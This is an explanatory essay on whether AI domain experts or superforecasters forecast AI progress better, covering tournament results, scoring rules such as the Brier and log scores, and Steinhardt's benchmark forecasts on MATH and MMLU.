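# Experts and superforecasters on AI questions: who forecasts better, and does fast progress favour experts?

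## The two groups, the hypothesis and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come largely from two groups of people. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and for AI they include machine-learning researchers, staff of AI companies, and economists and policy analysts who study the technology. Superforecasters are generalists who reached the top of earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics. In 2022, and again from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, put the same AI questions to both groups, and some of the outcomes are now known. The speed hypothesis is that AI changes too fast for generalists' methods, so experts should forecast it better.

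Governments and funders have to rely on forecasts when they decide how much to spend on AI safety or how early to regulate, and the forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The institute later brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI risk. The worried side, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the XPT's participants argued for four months, with incentives to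 share their best arguments, and that neither side materially moved the other, so the remaining way to judge between the groups is by their track records.

### How superforecasters earn the name

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five research groups competed to put the most accurate probabilities on world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. (Tetlock's earlier work, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, had found political specialists barely more accurate than chance.)

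*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. More than 2,200 people entered in the first year. Over both years, participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes. They could revise a forecast until its question closed, which took 102 days on average. After the first year, the project put the top 2%, sixty people, in five teams of twelve. These were the superforecasters, and in the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin.

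If the superforecasters had won by luck, their scores should have fallen back toward the average. They did not fall that year or the next, as the same team reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). So some of their success came from skill, though "skill" here includes more than judging probabilities well. Superforecasters worked with other superforecasters and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. It is unclear how much of their advantage would remain if they worked alone and answered once, which matters for later studies that use them that way.

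According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, and the organisers picked them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. One question, posed in September 2011, was whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of that year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate (how often such events had happened in past four-month periods), and lowered the figure as weeks passed without an incident. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and nearly everyone scored badly. The method is sound when there are plenty of similar past cases, but forecasters on an AI question may have to predict a number five years ahead in a series that began three years ago.

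Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, keeps the list of superforecasters and adds people who do very well on its public forecasting site, which also focuses on geopolitics. The institute's current survey draws on that list. Nobody had to forecast AI well to join it, and Hadshar acknowledges in her post that there is "limited evidence" that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields.

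### How studies choose domain experts

Experts don't have to pass a comparable test, and each study defines them differently. Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, described in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, treat anyone who has published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, as an expert. About 17% of the people Grace approached in 2022 replied. The XPT recruited partly through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked interested readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. It had so few AI specialists that *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a write-up of its questions on AI spending and algorithms, labelled all the non-superforecasters "experts". Only about two-thirds of them specialised in AI or in existential risk generally.

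The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in June 2025, has the most carefully selected experts so far. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, using citation counts, top-rated conference papers, work on leading AI models and positions at policy institutes. The panel has 60 superforecasters and 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

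None of these routes tests forecasting ability, so the usual comparison is between the top 2% of forecasters and experts of every level of forecasting ability. If the two groups did equally well, knowledge of AI could still be worth about as much as being in the top 2%. The groups can also overlap, since a superforecaster may follow AI closely and an expert may be very good at estimating probabilities.

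### What the speed hypothesis claims

The experts' advantage in a field is the average error of superforecasters minus the average error of experts who answered the same questions at the same time. The speed hypothesis is that this advantage is larger in fields that change faster. It could be true even if superforecasters were more accurate in every field, as long as their lead was smaller in the faster-changing ones. Experts could also be more accurate on AI questions even if the hypothesis were false.

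People who discuss the matter tend to run three claims together:

- Experts beat superforecasters on AI questions.
- They do so because AI moves fast.
- The same holds in any fast-moving field.

Enough scores on AI questions can show whether experts forecast better, but the scores alone can't show why. If experts do come out ahead, the speed hypothesis may be right: they may hear of new results months before generalists do, and those months may matter a lot in a fast field. But experts may also simply know more, as they would in a slow field. Or they may have expected more progress, as people who devote their careers to a technology often might, and happened to live through a boom that proved them right. The scores would look the same in each case. Testing whether experts also forecast better in other fast-moving fields requires evidence from those fields, and if experts lost there, the AI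 result would still hold.

The hypothesis is much more plausible if "pace" means how soon old data stop being a guide, either because a trend breaks or because new methods make the old series irrelevant. Steep growth alone is not especially hard for a generalist to forecast. If the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, rises ten points every year, that is rapid change, but anyone can forecast it by extending the trend line. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, points out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

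### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The log score here is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

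Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that an AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of next year. One says 5%, the other says 20%, and a system passes. The table gives their scores, along with the score of a third forecaster who said 1%.

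| Probability given | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance receives a Brier penalty 41% larger than one who gave it 20%, and a log penalty 86% larger. The difference between the two rules grows at lower probabilities. Moving from 5% to 1% adds only 0.08 to the Brier penalty but 1.61 to the log penalty. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty for a forecaster who said 0% is infinite. So if two groups both thought an AI advance unlikely, and one thought it far more unlikely than the other, their Brier scores will look rather similar after it happens.

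One surprise does not show that a 5% forecast was foolish. Each time such an event fails to happen, the 5% forecaster's Brier score is 0.0375 better than that of someone who said 20%, so seven non-events offset the loss from one event that does happen. Under the log score, it takes slightly more than eight. The 5% forecaster therefore does better overall if such events happen less than about one time in eight under the Brier score, or one in nine under the log score. If a single surge in AI progress decides eight questions at once, those questions provide less evidence than eight independent ones.

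Papers use different scales for Brier scores. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2 and, for yes-or-no questions, are twice the ones here.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score to isolate it:

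Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number that share the probability fₖ, oₖ the share of those that came true, and o the share that came true overall. The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. The third reflects how hard the questions were. A forecaster who always gives the base rate can be perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution. Superforecasters were better calibrated than other participants, but much of their accuracy came from resolution. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026, citing the 2015 study, that superforecasters told events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

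Calibration takes many questions to measure, and AI questions with known outcomes are still few.

### Scoring a number or a date

The answer to most AI questions is a number or a year rather than a yes or no, such as the score the best system will reach on a benchmark or the year a system will first do something. Forecasters usually answer these questions in percentiles, and LEAP typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gives those figures thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%.

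Murphy and colleagues score each percentile by its distance from the outcome, multiplied by a weight. For the 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for every point the forecast is too low and 0.25 for every point it is too high. The 28% answer would therefore get a penalty of 8 × 0.75 = 6 if the true share were 36%, but only 8 × 0.25 = 2 if it were 20%. The weights are reversed for the 25th percentile and equal for the median. As with the Brier score, an honest answer gives the best expected result.

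Calibration also applies to forecasts given as percentiles. Half of all outcomes should fall between a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles, with a quarter below that range and a quarter above it. If outcomes keep falling above the 75th percentile, the forecaster expects too little change, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

An analyst can also get the probability of a particular result from a set of percentiles, but has to fit a curve through them first. The person above gave three points, including a 25% chance of more than 28%. The chance of more than 40% could then be 10% or 3%, depending on the curve. Murphy and colleagues, who fit such curves to combine their experts' forecasts, warn that the results are less reliable in the tails. Surprises fall in the tails, where the log score is most sensitive.

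### One forecaster or many

A pooled forecast combines many forecasts into one, most simply by taking their median. Pooling helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose three people predict that a benchmark score will reach 40, 60 and 90, and it reaches 65. Their errors are 25, 5 and 25, an average of about 18, while their median misses by only 5. Pooling doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction. If they predict 30, 40 and 50 and the score reaches 80, their average error and the median's error are both 40.

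The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the XPT questions with known outcomes, medians were more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, so pooling forecasts made more than five times as much difference as group membership. If the experts' median is compared with a single superforecaster, the experts will probably win because their forecasts are pooled, not because of their expertise. Comparing the superforecasters' median with a single expert is just as unfair. Murphy and colleagues place their panel's medians beside the public predictions of individual AI company leaders, which is a reasonable way to show who expects what but would be an unfair test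 of accuracy.

Comparing two medians can also mislead when the groups differ in size or working conditions. On the XPT's questions about AI risk, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered, and a median of 30 people varies more by chance than a median of 88. The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with people's. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark's superforecaster baseline comes from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an obvious interest here, but the tournament data support its objection. In the second year, midway through a question's life, forecasters with probability training averaged a Brier score of 0.36 alone and 0.28 in teams, on the scale that runs to 2. The superforecasters, in their elite teams, averaged 0.19.

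## The case that experts forecast AI better

People who trust AI experts over superforecasters can accept that superforecasters are better at putting numbers on uncertainty. They argue that experts know things about AI that generalists learn late or never, and that in a fast-moving field this missing knowledge hurts generalists' forecasts more than good judgment helps them.

### The cost of old information

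Experts hear of results sooner than generalists. They may read a paper the week it comes out, or talk to the people who wrote it, while a generalist waits for newspapers to report it. This delay matters more when growth is faster. If a quantity doubles every T months, a figure that is d months old is too low by a factor of 2^(d/T). For a six-month-old figure and a quantity that doubles every four months, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the quantity doubles every five years, the factor is 2^0.1, and the figure is only about 7% too low.

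Old information makes forecasts worse mainly when the trend has changed and the forecaster doesn't know, because if the trend has held, extending it to today makes up for the delay. Suppose a quantity used to double every eight months but began doubling every four months half a year ago. A forecaster who extends the old trend from six-month-old data will put today's value too low by a factor of 1.7. Their forecast for a year from now will be too low by a factor of 4.8, because it uses the wrong growth rate for eighteen months. In a slow field, where the doubling time fell from ten years to five half a year ago, the same mistake would make the forecast for a year from now too low by a factor of only 1.11.

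This is the clearest reason to expect experts' advantage to grow as a field moves faster. But the six-month delay is only an illustration. We don't know how far superforecasters lag behind the research, and one who reads AI papers every week hardly lags.

### Knowing what will raise a score

An expert may also see a change coming before it shows up in any data. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, recorded such reasoning in unusual detail in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. In July 2022, he and his research group spent an hour forecasting the best scores that any AI system would have on two benchmarks by 30 June 2023. The benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, some at professional level.

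Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, held the record on MATH, at 50.3%. The group listed what had made Minerva good and considered how much more each factor could add. Minerva produced many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. Even for a smaller version of the model, at least one of 256 attempts was right on 68% of problems, 25 points more than the most common answer scored. A better way of choosing among the attempts could add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt found 8 easy to imagine. He expected about 5 points from more mathematical training, 4 from a better balance between the model's size and its training data, 3 to 5 from better prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and a couple from a larger model. His median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to 71%, if a big laboratory made the effort. He then raised his final median to 73%,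 towards the 74% on Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' forecasts.

The record on the day was 69.6%, so Steinhardt's forecast was good, but his reasons held up less well, and some of his errors cancelled out. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) attributed about 11 points of the gain to the larger and better-trained GPT-4, and 8 to training the model on step-by-step worked solutions, minus a point for having less mathematical training data than Minerva. He had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being bigger. He had expected the largest gain to come from a better way of choosing among attempts. One did arrive and was worth about 10 points, but it didn't count because the researchers had trained it on data that the rules excluded.

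The MMLU forecast makes a stronger case for technical knowledge. Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, held the record at 67.5%. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57, Chinchilla scored 54.9% and Minerva 75.0%. A system that combined both models' strengths would need no new ideas to gain 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. The median forecast on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, was then 72.5% for a date almost a year away. Steinhardt said at the time that this looked too low. His own median was 82%, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

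A forecaster could spot the mistake with two papers and some arithmetic, but only by knowing that the papers existed. The Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join, gave nearly the same forecasts on both benchmarks as Steinhardt, a professor. The crowd probably included many people who follow AI closely, so this is some evidence that a keen amateur can acquire the useful knowledge.

### When base rates stop working

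Superforecasters typically start from the base rate and adjust. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, worries about the habits people learn from short-term forecasting, such as expecting things to change more slowly than others think. Forecasters who predict no change can do well for years and then fail badly. He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. A four-year tournament has a 92% chance of containing no pandemic, so a forecaster who says 0% would probably rank above one who gives the correct 2%.

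The example overstates the problem for superforecasters, because the questions they qualified on left out such long shots. A milder version could still apply. If most of those questions rewarded predicting little change, the top scorers may have learned to expect too little change in AI.

When the MATH benchmark came out in January 2021, the best system scored about 7%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, MATH's creators observed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that real progress would need better algorithms. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected little progress. But in April 2022 Google published PaLM, the model on which it built Minerva. Steinhardt notes that prompting PaLM to write out its reasoning raised its score on an easier set of mathematics problems by about 40 points. The better algorithm was therefore public about three months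 before the MATH record jumped. Experts could have noticed it, but this report has no registered forecast from that spring to show whether any did.

Base rates were still useful after the jump. Steinhardt estimated that MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, a pace that would have meant 85% by June 2023. On other benchmarks, he saw that progress usually slows after a first big leap, so he assumed it would continue at 60% of the old pace and got 71%. The true figure was 69.6%, so this base rate did as well as the hour of technical analysis. His knowledge of the field helped him choose which past trends to compare with, though the 60% was a guess.

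### Results that only insiders know

Some experts know the answer before the question closes. In a comment under Steinhardt's 2023 review, a participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT said they had known GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did and had skipped the MMLU question for that reason. Another reader wanted insiders to bet, because their bets make a prediction market more accurate. A third replied that employees and outside testers have promised to keep secrets, and that betting on a secret breaks that promise even if it makes the market more accurate.

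If insiders stay out, the scores of expert panels understate what people in the field know. If insiders take part, their effect depends on how the organisers pool the forecasts. Two people who have seen the result can hardly move the median of a hundred forecasts, but in a market they can move the price until their money runs out. Either way, private information fits the speed hypothesis well. A laboratory that keeps a model to itself for six months puts every outsider six months behind, including superforecasters and university professors.

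Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies, who see unreleased models, were only slightly too optimistic. Private information would produce this order, but so would plain enthusiasm during a boom.

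### Steinhardt's forecasts, 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt began by commissioning generalist forecasters from Hypermind in mid-2021 to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave full probability distributions, so he could check whether each result fell within the range they thought likely.

In the first year, the only one in which a new method surprised everybody, the results on MATH and MMLU both fell in the far upper tail of the forecasts. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would pass 20% on MATH, and Minerva scored 50.3%. Steinhardt was the best-placed expert, since his own group had built MATH, but he was further off than these generalists, at least going by his informal remarks. In 2021 he wrote that the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were more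 aggressive than his, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

He registered proper forecasts for the following year, which the table shows beside Hypermind's. The Hypermind figures for 2023 are from July 2022, about a month before that round of forecasting closed.

| Benchmark and date | Hypermind's central forecast | Steinhardt's median | Best score |
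|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | none registered | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | none registered | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

In his 2023 review, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, about what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect. Hypermind beat him on MATH, with a narrower range that contained the result, but its MMLU range was far off.

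The XPT groups were harder to assess, because the tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030 and Steinhardt was writing in August 2023. He used a later Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the outcome. Its medians for 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. From this forecast, he estimated the probability that the true score would exceed each group's 95th percentile, which should be about 5% for a well-calibrated group. The probability was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts.

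Steinhardt said he made the substitution because the newer forecast had an extra year of data behind it and Metaculus had just done well. Still, the test favoured whoever agreed with Metaculus, so if the crowd there had overreacted to GPT-4, the more cautious superforecasters would have looked worse than they deserved. The crowd doesn't seem to have overreacted. The best MATH score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's 2021 Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that, on both benchmarks, the XPT's experts had given the eventual results a higher probability than its superforecasters had.

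The order at the top and bottom of the ranking is weakly supported, because Steinhardt had only two results and both depended on the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 set the MMLU record itself, and the researchers who set the MATH record started from it. If the rules had allowed the excluded method of choosing among attempts, the MATH score would have been around 80%, and Hypermind's forecast would have missed by 16 points instead of 5 or 6. Hypermind's software may also have contributed to its last place. The participant who had stayed out of the MMLU question recalled that an earlier version limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and also thought the platform's traders were less well informed.

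*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the experiment as evidence that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. That conclusion relies heavily on one professor's two forecasts and a comparison that used a stand-in. The review proposes running frequent tournaments on questions six to 24 months ahead and tracking each type of forecaster separately, which would provide better evidence.

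### Minerva: better judgment or earlier news?

Minerva raised the MATH record from 7% to 50% around the start of July 2022. The XPT's first round of forecasts was coming in at about the same time. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, while the AI experts' forecasts were much higher.

Most of the superforecasters probably hadn't heard about Minerva when they gave that figure, or had run out of time to change their answers, and Steinhardt allows for both possibilities. It is hard to believe that they knew the record had just risen by 43 points and still gave it only a one-in-twenty chance of rising by another 5 in about two years. Steinhardt adds that the experts may have done better simply because they were "aware of the Minerva result in time". He still counts the episode against the superforecasters' intuitions, reasonably, because a system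 had almost reached in 2022 a score they had put near the top of their range for 2024. But the Hypermind forecasters had made a similar mistake a year earlier, and so had Steinhardt.

The final round is a fairer comparison because its median forecast dates from October, when everyone had had about three months to hear of Minerva. One participant quoted Steinhardt's first-year results, 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7%, and took them as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts a good deal but remained more cautious than the experts, even after months of argument in which the experts could explain what they knew. Late news therefore accounts for much of the first gap but is a poor explanation for the gap that remained in October. That remaining gap could come from technical knowledge of the kind Steinhardt's group wrote down, or from a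 general expectation that AI will advance quickly.

If superforecasters mainly lack recent AI news, a good briefing before they answer would easily remove most of the experts' advantage. A briefing would help less if they mainly lack technical judgment, which is much harder to pass on.

### Narrow ranges, volunteers and hallway guesses

Steinhardt also saw weaknesses in the experts' forecasts. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost identical to the 80.7% he had registered himself, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. The later Metaculus forecast gave a 15% chance of a result above the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance of one above his. He thinks he did better because he had practised calibration, since most novices don't realise how wide a 95% range has to be. The experts' ranges were also narrower than the superforecasters'. The experts came out ahead because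 their ranges were higher, which would have hurt them if progress had stalled.

Self-selection may also make experts look more accurate than they are as a group. A tournament that recruits partly through an open call attracts researchers who take the trouble to register a forecast, and they are probably more likely to be right than those who don't. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well the average author at a machine-learning conference would forecast.

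A year earlier, Steinhardt had believed that experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. He attributes part of the reversal to effort, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the 2023 comparison used written probabilities with a small amount of money at stake. He concluded that experts can forecast well with some training and the right incentives, and that their formal predictions deserve more trust than their casual ones.

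Surveys of researchers, which usually involve neither training nor a reward for accuracy, point the same way. In Katja Grace's mid-2022 survey, machine-learning researchers expected it to take years for AI to be able to write a high-school history essay. Planned Obsolescence notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months. Researchers did better in her 2016 survey and were reasonably well calibrated overall, although language systems improved faster than they expected and robots and game-playing systems more slowly.

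## The case that forecasting skill carries over to AI

People who favour superforecasters argue that, even if experts know more about AI, turning knowledge into a good probability is a separate skill, which superforecasters have demonstrated and most experts haven't. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) describes expertise as an unusual store of facts about a subject, without a reliable way of turning those facts into predictions. If he is right, a generalist who learns enough of the facts could forecast better than the experts.

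### Forecasting on unfamiliar subjects

Superforecasters earned their reputation on subjects that many of them had never studied. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner describe Bill Flack, a retired US Department of Agriculture employee who answered about 300 questions and built an excellent record. A typical question might be about internet access in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone. Flack could start without knowing what the zone was, then read about it, weigh the arguments and estimate a probability. Forecasters who can do this can presumably also forecast results on an AI benchmark.

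Flack carried a set of habits from one question to the next, such as starting from a base rate and revising as news came in. Other people can learn some of these habits quickly. The Good Judgment Project's tutorial on basic forecasting concepts took about an hour to read and improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole tournament year.

In politics, knowledge also improves forecasts only up to a modest level. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put that level at about that of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and say that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing to accuracy beyond it. AI papers, benchmark results and product announcements are mostly public, so a diligent outsider could reach a similar level in AI.

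Those who favour experts can answer that the turning point comes later in a technical field. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay by the forecasting researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin for the American think tank IFP, accepts this for extreme cases, because people without training may not understand a question in research mathematics and their intuitions about physics soon fail. AI is a less extreme case. Anyone can understand a question about the best score on the MATH benchmark, but few outsiders would have known how much a model could gain by choosing better among its own attempts.

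Some of the relevant facts aren't public. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment conceded to Popular Science, in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that superforecasters add little when there isn't much public information, such as when governments act on classified data. The same problem arises with an AI company's unreleased model.

The case for superforecasters is stronger on the many AI questions that aren't technical, such as whether a legislature will pass an AI bill this year, whether a court will uphold a ban, or how many firms will pay for AI systems. Past bills, rulings and technologies supply base rates for these questions, and a machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of legislatures. The relevant domain expert would be a lawyer or an economist, and the questions would be much like those on which superforecasters earned that title.

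But the answers often depend on how capable AI becomes. Forecasters who expect weak systems also tend to expect small budgets and slow adoption. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that, according to a leak, GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. Expecting too little of the technology was enough to get this business question wrong.

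### Tetlock's study of expert judgment

The best-known evidence that knowing a subject is different from being able to forecast it comes from a study that Tetlock ran from 1984 to 2004 and published in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007), he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Questions included whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether war would break out in Korea. Participants gave probabilities for subjects inside and outside their specialties, and Tetlock compared their accuracy with that of non-experts, simple rules and statistical models.

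The specialists did barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from outside the specialty. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models did better than everyone.

Tetlock compared the average expert to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and Gardner explain that the average expert did no better than chance on many of his questions, but not on all of them. Experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. The average also combined experts who had some real foresight with others who did worse than guessing. Many people now repeat the result as "experts do no better than chance", but Tetlock calls the conclusion that all expert forecasts are useless "nonsense".

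Tetlock's "dilettantes", the outsiders who nearly matched the specialists, were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their precise area, according to a comment by Leech under Leech and Yagudin's review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Undergraduates did far worse. A comparable dilettante on AI might be a computer scientist from another branch of the field. Tetlock's study is therefore good evidence against paying extra for narrow specialists, but it didn't include anyone with a proven forecasting record, so it couldn't show that such people beat experts.

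The economist Bryan Caplan also objects, in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock left out questions experts would find too easy, and so excluded matters on which a field firmly agrees. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, but not that they know as little as their scores suggest. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the answer options helped the chimpanzee, Tetlock's stand-in for random guessing, by ruling out absurd forecasts such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Many AI questions have no such options. Anyone forecasting next year's best benchmark score must first work out which scores are plausible, and knowledge of the field helps with that.

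### Foxes, hedgehogs and specialists

The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, which Tetlock described with two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explained events with one big theory, spoke confidently and often called things certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many theories and sources, and readily said "maybe". Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no such difference. The foxes beat chance and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, while the hedgehogs did worse than both. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%.

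Superforecasters think much as the foxes did, which is a large part of the reason to expect their skill to carry over to AI. If thinking style matters more than subject knowledge, a fox from outside the field should forecast AI questions better than a hedgehog who works in it.

But an outsider may still forecast AI less accurately than an open-minded AI expert, the kind Tetlock calls a fox. Among the foxes in his study, specialists forecast better than people from outside the specialty, so knowledge helped those who used it well. When Long Now (2007), a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, asked Tetlock which experts had been most right about the Iraq war, he named the regional specialists, a single case but one consistent with that finding. The study supports preferring open-minded experts to dogmatic ones, which is different from preferring generalists to experts.

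### Skill proved where little changes

Tetlock's study and the superforecasters' later record are both open to a more basic doubt, because little usually changes in world politics before a question resolves. Most governments survive the year and most tense borders stay quiet, which is why the more-of-the-same rule did so well. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the hedgehogs predicted too much change. Forecasting contests on such questions reward caution, the habit that Sempere feared would mislead people who forecast AI.

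Superforecasters can't have won just by betting on the status quo, as the crude version of this charge claims. Much of their accuracy came from resolution, and someone who gives every possible change the same low probability has no resolution.

"More of the same" can also mean growth at the same rate. If a quantity grows from 10 to 20 to 40 over two years, a forecaster who expects no change predicts 40 for next year, while one who expects it to double again predicts 80. The superforecasters' method allows them to predict 80. On the MATH benchmark in 2023, Steinhardt's estimate from past rates of progress came within two points of the result.

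Breaks in the trend are harder to forecast. Neither version of the rule would have predicted Minerva's jump on MATH, for example. The political tournaments showed that superforecasters could tell which of several possible changes would happen in the next few months. The tournaments are much weaker evidence that superforecasters can judge how far a number will move over several years in a field where large jumps are common.

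### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the best forecasters in the government's tournament had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts, who could read intercepts and other secret data. If generalists could beat specialists with secret information, they might well beat AI researchers who hear of results early.

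People usually support the claim with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament, and his colleagues. Analysts at the intelligence agencies traded shares in possible events on an internal prediction market, using points instead of money, and the prices served as joint forecasts. Goldstein's team compared those prices with the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market, which scored 0.23.

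Leech and Yagudin argue that the figure reflects a difference in pooling method as well as a difference between people. Yagudin also co-leads a group of competitive forecasters, so the pair had no obvious reason to understate forecasters' skill. In the analysts' market, people had more influence when they were more confident and bet more. The project pooled recent forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to volunteers with good records, and then "extremized" the result by moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 100%.

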